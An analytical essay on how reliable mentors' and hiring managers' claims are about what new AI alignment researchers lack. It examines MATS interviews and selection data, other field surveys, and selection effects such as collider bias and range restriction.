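# How far to trust mentors and hiring managers on what new AI alignment researchers lack

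## What do mentors and hiring managers say newcomers lack, and how were they asked?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Their work is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, policy and governance. Many enter through fellowships, short programmes in which an experienced researcher, the mentor, supervises a beginner's project. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Most of the published advice on what those people should learn beforehand comes from mentors, research leads and hiring managers.

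A newcomer here is someone who is applying to alignment research or closely related work, or is in their first year or two of it. Practitioner testimony is what mentors, research leads and hiring managers say about newcomers in interviews, surveys and posts. A skill gap is a skill newcomers have less of than the work needs.

John Teichman of MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the larger fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He wrote afterwards that "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate is research taste", which he defined as the ability to pick promising research directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. This hedged sentence is his own summary, not an interviewee's words, and he didn't say how many interviewees held that view.

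For that sentence to be good evidence about newcomers, the interviewees would need to have watched a fair number of them choose and scope projects, since a manager who only assigns experiments never sees anyone's taste. They would also need to distinguish poor taste from too little time or an honest difference of opinion about which questions matter. Most importantly, their answer would need to have been different if newcomers had plenty of taste. If a research lead would name taste in any year, about any group of juniors, the answer provides very little information.

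### Four rounds of questions

MATS has asked this question twice. Before Teichman's interviews, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 people for its 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In 2025 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders and sent the findings to its newsletter subscribers as *Survey results*. The fourth source, *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, is undated and comes from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk.

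| Source | Respondents | How the askers chose them | Subject | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues, early 2024 | 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts, all anonymous | As "key figures" in the field | Which kinds of researcher each type of organisation wants | A "distilled consensus" with rankings |
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | From MATS's own understanding of the field | Talent needs, hiring constraints, skill gaps | A synthesis of impressions by one interviewer |
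| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 38 people running organisations | As "top figures"; no further detail | Future hires, ways to build skills, qualities hardest to find | A newsletter summary |
| BlueDot, undated | 10 or more hiring managers | No detail | Hiring needs | Composite job profiles, meant as illustrations |

None of the four sources includes a questionnaire, a response rate or a count of how many people gave each answer. Teichman called his work "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study" and warned that he had held fewer interviews on governance than on technical research. yams and colleagues left governance organisations out of their analysis because they doubted they had enough data. Both MATS reports also summarise funders' views together with those of people who supervise juniors every week, although a funder reads proposals and may never see a newcomer at work.

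The 2024 report's main claim is about types of people more than individual skills. yams and colleagues sorted researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; Connectors, who develop new theoretical ideas and link them to experiments; and Amplifiers, who know the research well enough to manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted Iterators, nearly all expected to benefit from Amplifiers as they grew, and few wanted Connectors. Research taste played a modest role. Several interviewees looking for an Amplifier with vision said the job strictly required skills such as compromise, and would "merely benefit from research taste".

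About eighteen months later, Teichman's main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise. He reported that organisations without time to train anyone hire only people who need little supervision. Besides research taste, his interviewees wanted people who could navigate large production codebases and coordinate across teams, and for governance work they wanted direct experience of government. The change since 2024 is smaller than the sentence about taste suggests, because technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators. Their forecast had changed, though, and a majority now expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that nobody had specifically assessed it, though the categories still seemed sound.

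The other two sources name different shortages. The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the AI field. None of these is a research skill, and two are matters of background that no fellowship could supply. BlueDot heard a demand for people who care about AI risk, can own and lead work independently, and can "hit the ground running". Its profile of a research lead describes a recognised expert with publications and a strong professional network. Such a person is not a newcomer, so the profile is little help in identifying what newcomers lack.

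More recent testimony widens the disagreement. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering the field, reported from conversations with about 30 senior leaders that the hardest roles to fill "are not research roles". They meant generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff, founders and communications people.

Some of this conflict arises because respondents had different jobs in mind. The newsletter says a talented person with one to three years of relevant experience may need only a short course or fellowship to get hired, but it explicitly excludes technical research roles. BlueDot's and Teichman's stricter accounts are largely about senior or technical posts. But a dispute in the comments under the 2024 report shows that people can agree on the facts of hiring and still rank the needs differently. A member of Anthropic's interpretability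 team, which studies the internal workings of models, objected that management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that research engineers mattered more than the report implied. yams answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Iterators therefore rank first by the number of people an organisation wants, while the manager ranks first as the single vacancy holding it back. Another reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. One of the report's authors replied that they had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations.

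Żurek, who reviewed about three years of posts on hiring needs, read BlueDot's findings as confirmation of Teichman's. The two sources agree on independence and seniority, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Neither source names its interviewees, so some of the same managers may have spoken to both. Employers in almost any field would also probably say they want independent workers. Żurek warned that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable, and that authors often don't define "research".

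### Three meanings of a skill gap

In everyday terms, Teichman's claim is that "newcomers lack research taste". This could mean that applicants as a whole lack it, before any filtering, that the people a programme has already accepted lack it, or that organisations want more people with taste than they can find. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

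As a claim about the applicant pool, the claim means that a random applicant would probably choose and scope projects badly. The natural way to check this is to give every applicant a work test, a set task that resembles the job and that graders score by a fixed standard. Interviewing hiring managers is a poor substitute, since most of them meet only the applicants who pass earlier rounds.

As a claim about accepted fellows, it means people who passed a demanding selection still depend on a mentor to choose their questions. Mentors have direct experience of this, but some of Teichman's interviewees complained that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Teichman's definition of taste includes that independence, so even mentors, who are best placed to judge whether fellows lack taste, are sometimes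 unsure.

A reported shortage of taste need not involve any defect in newcomers. Teichman's definition of taste includes working "without constant guidance", and his main finding is that senior researchers have little guidance to spare. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours of direction a week. An organisation with a free mentor would find her adequate, but one whose senior staff are fully booked would say she lacked taste. The reported gap could therefore grow as mentors got busier, even if newcomers stayed as good as before or improved. Rising demand for taste would have the same effect, and Teichman's interviewees expected demand to rise as AI systems take on more of the execution.

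The shortage reading seems the most natural, because he was asking about hiring and wrote for people who design training programmes. The phrase "to cultivate" is about how hard taste is to teach, which is a separate question. If the shortage reading is right, a newcomer can learn from the sentence that employers prize taste, but not that she has less of it than the work needs.

It is easier to tell that a claim is about a shortage when it states both supply and demand. Kairos and Constellation, for example, say that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. Kairos and Constellation base these figures on their own experience and on anecdotes, but they do specify which jobs they mean and what they counted as qualified.

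### MATS and its selection analysis

Checking what mentors and hiring managers say in interviews requires records of newcomers that do not rely on anyone's memory. The fullest public set of such records covers MATS. MATS describes its autumn 2026 programme as a ten-week funded fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations. Fellows work in streams, each run by a mentor or group of mentors who choose and supervise their own fellows.

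The records appear in MATS (2026), a set of 31 online analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses link application records, test scores, mentor evaluations, alumni publications and an alumni survey across five cohorts, the latest from summer 2026. That cohort had no mentor evaluations yet, so every comparison with mentors' scores uses earlier cohorts.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out how the summer 2026 selection took about 2,200 applicants down to about 120 offers. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then graded the remaining applications against rubrics, and for the empirical track, which covers experimental research, MATS combined the grades into a composite score:

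composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution part of the composite score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also scaled down the research grade of applicants whose experience was further from the streams they wanted. It used the composite score to decide who advanced, and the streams then ranked their own applicants.

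Mentors score their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, but not on research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test of research taste given to applicants. They assessed a hypothetical research direction, and graders placed them in tiers from "exceeds expectations" to "below expectations". Among the 393 applicants who took the test, the correlation between test score and composite score was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, which means the two were almost unrelated.

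The analysis needs to be treated with caution because its author writes as "I" but is not named, and it is not on MATS's own website. Parts of it also look machine-written. Its caveats include notes such as "Saved to project memory", the kind of remark a coding assistant leaves. The author wrote in May that the summer programme had "just started", but MATS's *Summer 2026* lists it as running from June through August.

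Some summaries also contradict the tables beneath them. According to the text of MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data can account for under 25% of the variation in mentors' scores in every cohort, but the table gives 8%, 34% and 26%. The same table lists 57, 67 and 55 fellows, while the overview, MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, lists 37, 58 and 55. According to the summary in MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60–80% of the variation in mentors' scores, but the range in the table is 60–69%.

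These look more like careless summaries than invented data. The analysis includes details an outsider would struggle to invent, such as the number of duplicate applications in each cohort and, in MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, a fault in the application form that swapped two panels. Its figures of roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors match MATS's own page, though anyone could have copied those. MATS does not appear to have publicly confirmed the data or the authorship. The records are probably genuine, but outsiders can't rerun the calculations. Where the text and table disagree, it is safer to trust the table.

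## Which newcomers do mentors and hiring managers get to see?

A mentor in the summer 2026 MATS programme worked with some of the roughly 6% of applicants who got through selection. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number left at each stage. The last column adds who could see them.

| Point in the selection | People | Share of applicants | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
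| Application | 2,203 | 100% | A language model |
| Past the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | Language models, which grade the materials |
| Mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | The streams each applicant chose |
| Invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | The streams that sent the invitation |
| On at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | The streams that ranked them |
| Offer | 126 | 5.7% | The mentor, for the length of the fellowship |

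The largest cut came before mentor review, when grading removed 1,187 people who had passed the first screen. Mentors never read their applications, though MATS lists one exception, a mentor who ran his own selection in parallel. The streams then passed over 615 of the remaining 804 applicants.

No stream saw all 804 either, because each read applications only from people who had chosen it. Mentors also know very few fellows well, because each supervises one or two per cohort. Summer 2026 had slightly more fellows than mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Some mentors share a stream and will know each other's fellows, but a mentor who has taken part three times may still be generalising from five or six people.

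The share of applicants who reached mentor review also varied by track. It was about 45% in policy and strategy and 25% in compute infrastructure, although people could choose several tracks and some count towards both figures. Two mentors who talk about "applicants" may therefore mean quite different groups.

MATS's staff can look at all 2,203 records, which contain CVs, written answers and test scores but don't show how the rejected applicants would have done as fellows. A later employer sees fewer people but can learn more about each of them, for example by reading a former fellow's paper and calling her mentor. However, it never learns who lost the place to her. Employers that run their own fellowships can observe beginners for longer. Anthropic, for example, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

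Some people are missing from all of these views. Applying takes a lot of time, and nobody records who decides against it. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on stream-specific forms, 2 on a coding assessment and 3 on a work test. Someone with a full-time job and children might well not apply. Rejected applicants mostly disappear from view too. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of the people it turned down, although all of them hold those people's scores and contact details.

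A lack of research taste among fellows implies an even greater lack among rejected applicants only if the selection favours taste. The composite score was almost unrelated to the research-taste test, so the summer 2026 selection may have been more or less random with respect to taste. Selecting on two traits at once can even create a gap among fellows that the applicants as a whole don't have. Mentors' comments about fellows therefore can't be applied to the applicant pool without a further argument.

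### Comparing one cohort with another

Mentors often want to say whether newcomers are getting better or worse. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who entered the first stage, and the rate among people who completed every stage was about 7%. The summer 2026 rate of 5.7% falls between the two 2025 figures, so it's unclear whether that cohort was harder to get into than the 2025 one, but most of the tightening had happened by 2025.

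A lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that the fellows improved, because the rate would also fall if a thousand more people applied who had no chance of getting in. When a reader raised this objection to the MATS figures, the reply was that the figures were never meant to be conclusive on their own.

The applicant pool has also changed. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the following winter and 2,210 for summer 2026. The share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. The table shows only 8% for summer 2026, but that cohort's education figures add up to just 75%, so a change in how the form recorded degrees seems more likely than a real drop.

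The mentors are a different group too. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. The applications mentors read have also changed. Up to summer 2025, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added some central review for winter 2026, and in summer 2026 the central stages removed nearly two thirds of applicants before any stream reviewed them. A mentor who took part in both summer 2025 and summer 2026 could notice a clear rise in the standard of applications simply because the weak ones no longer reached her.

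Mentors' scores for their fellows barely reflect any of this. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average scores out of ten of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The share of fellows scoring at least 8 was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The analysis concludes that quality did not clearly jump, though the last cohort did best on both measures. The fellows may have been about equally good, or mentors may have scored each fellow against others they had known, which would keep the scores much the same even if the true level rose or fell.

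Other fellowships are at least as selective. Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, put its own acceptance rate in 2026 at about 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1–5%. An unpublished tally from the same spring also listed many fellowships with rates below 3%. These rates understate a newcomer's chance of getting a place somewhere, because the same people apply to several programmes. If everyone applied to five programmes, each programme accepted 3%, and nobody got two places, about 15% of applicants would get a place. MATS's 126 summer offers equal only 5 or 6% of the number of people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026.

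Many fellowships nonetheless took fewer people than they had room for. This gives some support to the mentors who report a shortage, since a programme with plenty of applicants would presumably fill its empty places if it thought more applicants were good enough. It doesn't show that the programme's standard is right. Testing that would require following up applicants who fell just below it.

### Open job adverts

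Mentors see too few weak candidates, but an employer who advertises a job to anyone sees too many. Joel Spolsky, who co-founded the software company Fog Creek, explained why on his blog, Joel on Software (2005), after hearing many software firms boast of hiring the top 1%. A firm that picks one person from 200 applicants hasn't found the top 0.5% of programmers, because the other 199 apply elsewhere. In his deliberately extreme example, the worst 199 of a million programmers apply for every job, and everyone else gets hired at the first attempt. Every employer then rejects 199 of its 200 applicants and believes it is being extremely selective, although it is hiring from the top 99.98%.

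A less extreme case works the same way. If 50 strong job seekers apply for 2 jobs each and 50 weak ones apply for 20 each, the strong ones send only 100 of the 1,100 applications, or about 9%. A hiring manager with 200 of these applications would find about 18 good ones and might tell an interviewer that nine in ten newcomers aren't up to the work, when half of them are. If writing tools then let the weak candidates send 60 applications each, the share from strong candidates would fall to about 3%, and newcomers would seem to the manager to have got much worse, although nobody's ability had changed.

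In *Finding Great Developers* (Joel on Software, 2006), Spolsky guessed that a great developer applies for perhaps four jobs in a career, while the least qualified apply for 300 or 1,000 at a time. He admitted that he was exaggerating and offered no data beyond his own experience of hiring. But even if his numbers are wrong, weak candidates will be overrepresented among applicants whenever they apply more often than strong ones.

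MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that they do. In summer 2026, streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 applicants who had applied before, against 6.2% of first-timers. Among people who reached mentor review in the empirical track, the gap was proportionally smaller (25.9% against 14.6%), although the MATS analyses disagree about how many people that group contained. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known, so nearly half of the "newcomers" whom streams wanted had applied before.

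This is not surprising, given how long a MATS application takes. A rejected applicant can't quickly send it to 300 employers, and someone whose work hasn't improved may not try again. But later applications to other programmes take less time. yeedrag advised putting effort into the MATS form because other fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can mostly reuse their answers. The MATS records don't show how many other programmes each applicant tried, so Spolsky's effect could still hold across the field as a whole.

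His own account also suggests that the effect is weaker for beginners. Nearly everyone has to apply for a first job, including people who will later move only by invitation, which is why he recruited interns so aggressively. He drew about 200 applications for each internship. The argument therefore applies best to experienced people and to adverts that anyone can answer in a few minutes. Generalist posts in AI safety seem close to that description. If an employer finds five qualified people among several hundred applications, there may be a real shortage, or the applications may have come from the same few hundred people who applied everywhere else. Counting distinct people across employers would help to show which explanation is right. Kairos is building a database of applicants who agree to let organisations share their records, which might eventually make such a count possible.

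Many employers don't rely on adverts. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on eight interviews with people who run organisations or hire for them, mostly in governance and in programmes that bring people into the field. Four said outright that they usually hire through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds tended to attract few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough. The leader of a small research organisation said that finding generalists wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had recently filled its last difficult vacancy. So whether a manager reports a shortage can depend as much on whom she already knows as on how many capable people are looking for work.

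### Colleagues who lasted

Mentors and hiring managers also need someone to compare newcomers with, and the obvious choice is their own colleagues, who are the people who stayed. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He judged this quickly and without a formal definition. His sample includes only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it, so the true share is probably lower.

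Suppose ten people start out with research taste scored from 1 to 10, averaging 5.5, and the two weakest leave. The eight who stay averaged 6.5 when they started. A new group with the same spread as the original ten will look a point worse than the survivors did at the same stage, and worse still compared with the survivors now, after years of practice. The one-point gap depends on the weaker people leaving first. If people leave mainly because their grants run out, the survivors were no better as beginners than the original group.

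A senior researcher may also compare newcomers with herself as a beginner, but memory is unreliable here. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) reports five studies of how American adults compare today's children with those of their own youth. Better-read adults were especially likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading. Adults with larger vocabularies were more likely to think children were becoming less intelligent, although measured intelligence in the United States had been rising. In the last study, 1,500 adults took a test of how well-read they were and were told, at random, that they had scored in the top or the bottom 15%. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, which made them slightly less critical of children today.

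The research leads whom MATS interviewed presumably owe their positions partly to good taste. If the same pattern holds among researchers, taste is the trait they would most readily find lacking in beginners and most overestimate in their younger selves. The parallel is loose, because the experimental effect was very small and most adults have no professional reason to observe children closely, whereas mentors may discuss a fellow's project with her every week. Those discussions give mentors good evidence about how fellows work now but none about how earlier beginners worked, so their claim that fellows scope projects badly deserves more trust than a claim that fellows do it worse than the mentors' own generation did.

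### Experienced people trying to get in

Employers say little about people who arrive after long careers in other fields. After their first round, the interviewers behind *AI safety is maturing* spoke to 25 more people, of whom 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 were leaders and recruiters. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in fields such as law, government, healthcare and operations. Most came forward because of the first article, so people with a grievance are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Few of the professionals seem to have wanted research posts, so their accounts are more relevant to governance and generalist jobs than to alignment research.

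Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort, and five had started building something of their own. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers see very little of this. They may notice that a candidate has withdrawn, but not that her savings ran out. The candidates who remain are there partly because they could afford to wait.

Hiring managers described how little attention an application can get. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Estimates of the time spent on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reviewing all 670 would take between about 6 and 56 hours. One manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance at once, while others complained of CVs tailored so closely to the advert that they couldn't be genuine. One organisation found that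 candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and that somebody with a less obvious background did very well. This supports managers who say that many applicants can't do the job, but it also suggests that managers who judge by CVs will often be wrong about which ones.

Some of the reported gaps may come from how employers interpret candidates' careers. Three organisations admitted they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described checking candidates' values through signs such as event attendance and familiar vocabulary, which a capable outsider would lack whatever her values. Teichman's interviewees wanted direct experience of government for governance work. But a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people in AI safety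 that former officials are too rigid for it. A recruiter who matches candidates with organisations described being asked to screen people for research taste and judgement without any shared definition of either, so a candidate could fail on taste with one employer and pass with another.

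## Can selection create a skill gap that the applicants do not have?

Suppose that coding skill and research taste are unrelated among applicants, and that each follows a normal distribution. We score each trait in standard deviations from the average applicant, so about two thirds of applicants fall between −1 and +1 on each. A programme adds the two scores and accepts the top 5.7%, the share of MATS applicants who got offers in summer 2026. To get in, an applicant needs a total of at least 2.24.

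Someone with average taste then gets in only if she codes better than almost 99% of applicants. Someone whose taste is two standard deviations above average can get in with coding only slightly better than average. Here are six imagined people from such a cohort:

| Fellow | Coding | Taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
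| E | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| F | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The correlation between coding and taste is −0.74 among these six but zero among applicants. Both traits affect who gets in, so looking only at the people who got in creates a correlation between the traits. Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox.

A has better taste than 62% of applicants, but a mentor who supervised A and B would see two strong coders who seemed weak at choosing questions, and might conclude that good coders lack taste. In a large cohort chosen this way, the half who are better at coding than at taste would average 1.98 on coding and 0.86 on taste, and the other half would average 0.86 on coding and 1.98 on taste. Even the lower average is higher than the scores of about 80% of applicants. Only about 3% of the cohort would have less taste than the average applicant.

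The cohort as a whole would average 1.42 on both traits. Collider bias could therefore mislead a mentor into saying that the strong coders lack taste, but it wouldn't make fellows in general look worse at taste than at coding. Teichman's sentence about taste doesn't single out strong coders, so collider bias is a poor explanation of it.

### How large the effect is

Call the correlation in the applicant pool r. The sum of the two scores then has a variance of 2(1 + r), the difference between them has a variance of 2(1 − r), and the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. Accepting only people with high sums shrinks the variance of the sum to a fraction v of what it was, and leaves the variance of the difference alone. The covariance of the two traits is a quarter of the first variance minus the second, and the variance of each trait is a quarter of the two added together. Dividing one by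 the other gives:

correlation among those accepted = (v(1 + r) − (1 − r)) / (v(1 + r) + (1 − r))

If the sum is rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, then v = 1 + cm − m², where c is the cutoff and m is the average of everyone above it. For the top 5.7%, c is 1.58 and m is 2.01, so v is about 0.143. A correlation of zero between coding and taste among applicants then becomes −0.75 among fellows, and a correlation of +0.5 becomes −0.40. The correlation among applicants would have to be above 0.75 for the correlation among fellows to be positive.

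Simulations give the same results. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, selected the top half of a simulated pool by the sum of two scores. Among those selected, a correlation of zero between the scores became −0.47, and one of 0.50 became 0.05. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated admissions to physics doctorates. When he admitted the top 23% by the sum of a test score and research experience, two traits that were unrelated among applicants had a correlation of −0.62 among those admitted.

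Sackett and colleagues also give a real example, from 1,787 Belgian medical and dental students. The correlation between the students' scores on a science test and a cognitive ability test was only 0.13, although such tests usually agree quite well. The students had all passed an entrance examination that combined these two tests with two others, and only about 30% of candidates passed. After correcting for that selection, Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.46 among all candidates.

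Selection can explain almost any negative correlation, even one that isn't real. Peter Norvig of Google once said in a talk that winning programming contests correlated with doing worse on the job. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) used simulated data to show how this could happen. If Google gave contest skill too much weight in hiring, contest winners would do worse than their colleagues even if contest skill predicted better job performance among programmers in general. Norvig later said that the correlation had come from a small data set and disappeared with more data. A mentor who has worked with five or six fellows has far less data than Google had.

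### When the effect is weaker

Real selection is noisier than adding two exact scores. The formula accounts for this noise if v becomes 1 − q(1 − v), where q is the share of the variation in selection scores that comes from the two traits. If luck and grading errors make up half the variation, the −0.75 shrinks to −0.27, and the −0.40 becomes +0.26. So with moderate noise, traits that go together among applicants still go together among fellows.

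Extra traits weaken the effect in the same way. If a programme adds a third unrelated trait with equal weight, the correlation between the first two is −0.40. With ten such traits it is −0.09. Unequal weights also weaken the effect. In the simulation by Sackett and colleagues, a pool correlation of 0.50 fell to 0.05 when the two traits had equal weight, to 0.13 when one counted three times as much as the other, and to 0.25 when it counted ten times as much.

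If a programme sets a separate minimum for each trait, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Two traits that are unrelated among applicants then stay unrelated among fellows, as Small confirmed in his simulation. Fellows would still be above the applicant average on both.

In the summer 2026 selection at MATS, the composite score allowed a strong research record to make up for weaker engineering, so collider bias could well appear between those two. Taste was not part of the composite, but streams did seem to care about it. Among the 393 applicants who took the research-taste test, MATS found that a ranked applicant outscored an unranked one about 63% of the time on the taste test and 62% on the composite. Chance would give 50%, so neither score had much influence on the streams' choices. On a rough calculation that treats all the scores as normally distributed, ranking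 would move the correlation between the two scores from 0.03 to about −0.03. The true effect could be larger if the test measures taste badly and the streams judged it better in interviews, but a correlation of −0.75 looks far too strong for this cohort.

### Range restriction

Collider bias is easy to confuse with range restriction, which weakens a correlation when we observe only people within a narrow band of scores. In Small's example, age has little to do with who runs fastest among students of about twenty, but twenty-year-olds still outrun toddlers and people in their eighties.

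Suppose a programme selects on coding alone, and coding has a correlation of 0.5 with later research performance among applicants. Among the top 5.7% of coders, the correlation would be only 0.21. The standard correction for direct selection on one variable reverses this:

corrected correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among the accepted people, and u is the standard deviation of coding in the pool divided by its standard deviation among those accepted. In this example u is about 2.6, and the formula turns 0.21 back into 0.5. The formula assumes that performance rises linearly with coding and varies equally at every level of coding.

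If r is zero, the numerator is zero, so the corrected correlation is also zero, however narrow the range. This matters for the MATS finding that coding-test scores were almost unrelated to mentors' later scores for fellows, because range restriction alone can't turn a real relation in the pool into a true zero among fellows. Chance in a small sample could produce an observed zero, as could a relation that levels off once someone codes well enough. Otherwise, something else that got people in would have to offset the effect of coding skill.

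Small's simulation shows how selection can create such a gap through collider bias. Test scores and research experience mattered equally for performance, and among all students each had a correlation of about 0.50 with performance. When admissions gave the test twice the weight of experience, the test's correlation with performance among admitted students fell to 0.03. Students with little experience had been admitted for their high scores, and their poor performance cancelled out the advantage of scoring well.

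The difference between the two effects is clearest in basketball. In *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) found no significant correlation between height and either points scored or overall contribution to winning among 540 players from the 2018 NBA season. The players' heights ran from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, which is not a narrow range, but short players only reach the NBA if they are exceptional in other ways.

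Huber and colleagues conclude from this that a correlation of zero between a test and success is some evidence that the test is useful. If a programme selects partly on a useless test, the people who got in because of it will be weaker in the things that matter, so the test will correlate negatively with success among those admitted. The argument depends on the test having influenced who got in, and on the other criteria being good ones. If mentors mostly ignored the test, a correlation of zero suggests that the test is useless.

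Huber and colleagues knew of no way to correct for this kind of selection. Sackett and colleagues recovered the right answer in simulations and apparently in the Belgian data, but they had the total score that decided who got in. A mentor who chooses fellows by overall impression has no such total. Using the ordinary range-restriction formula instead can give a badly wrong answer. In Sackett and colleagues' simulation, it raised the misleading 0.05 only to 0.07, when the true figure was 0.50.

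Range restriction would explain little of why MATS found a correlation of only 0.03 between composite and taste test scores. The 393 people who took the taste test had already passed a cut on the composite, but even if their composite scores were as tightly bunched as in the coding example, the correction would raise the correlation only to 0.08. A better reason to doubt the result is that graders had flagged 24 of the 393 for misusing AI tools, and those 24 had taste scores that averaged about as high as the top tier's.

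MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared the composite with scores on a five-hour engineering test set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. The correlation was 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test. The analysis suggests it would probably be higher among all applicants, because these 87 had already passed several rounds. The same correction as before raises it to about 0.12. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem than this selection effect. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is −0.17 to 0.26 before the correction and −0.42 to 0.58 after it, so the composite could be a good guide to engineering skill or a slightly misleading one.

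One argument against correcting at all is that corrections can make a test look better than it is for actual decisions. It comes from *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools. In one case the correction doubled a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50. For MATS, the corrected figure is more relevant to a first screen of all 2,203 applicants, and the uncorrected one is more useful to a stream choosing among the few hundred who remain.

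### Skills the filter does not measure

A programme can also create an apparent gap in a skill by not measuring it. Suppose it accepts the top 5.7% on coding and ignores taste. The fellows would average 2.01 on coding and, if the two traits are unrelated, zero on taste, the same as the applicants. Mentors would meet outstanding coders with ordinary taste, and could easily describe them as lacking taste.

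If taste and coding skill are positively correlated among applicants, the gap narrows but doesn't close. The fellows' average taste would be 2.01 times the correlation in the pool, so a correlation of 0.5 would put it at about 1.0, still one standard deviation below their coding. *Why the tails come apart* gives a similar example from baseball, where a pitch's speed leaving the hand is closely related to its speed crossing the plate, but the fastest pitches by one measure aren't the fastest by the other.

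If a programme ignores taste when selecting fellows, taste will also seem more important than it is. Suppose research performance depends equally on coding and taste, and the two are unrelated. Among applicants, each accounts for half of the differences in performance. Among fellows chosen for coding, everyone codes well but taste varies as much as before, so taste accounts for about 87% of the differences. A mentor comparing her best and worst fellows would correctly notice that they differ mainly in taste. She might then call taste the most essential skill, although coding matters just as much and seems unimportant only because the programme has already rejected applicants who can't code.

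This explanation fits the complaint about taste better than collider bias does, because it applies to fellows in general. It also fits the summer 2026 selection, whose central stages ignored taste. But Teichman's interviewees spoke in late 2025, before that selection, so the explanation can account for what they said only if earlier selection and ordinary hiring also neglected taste. The streams that chose earlier fellows were free to look for it.

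The explanation also requires mentors to judge a fellow's taste relative to the fellow's other skills. A mentor might instead ask whether the fellow can choose a project worth ten weeks of work. Average taste may not be good enough for that, however well the fellow codes.

### Which claims survive

"The strong coders lack taste" is the claim that selection alone can most easily produce. "Taste is the fellows' weakest skill" is nearly as doubtful, since it could be true of any skill a programme doesn't select for. "Taste separates good fellows from poor ones" may be accurate, but it's risky advice for someone who hasn't yet got in, because her coding might be keeping her out.

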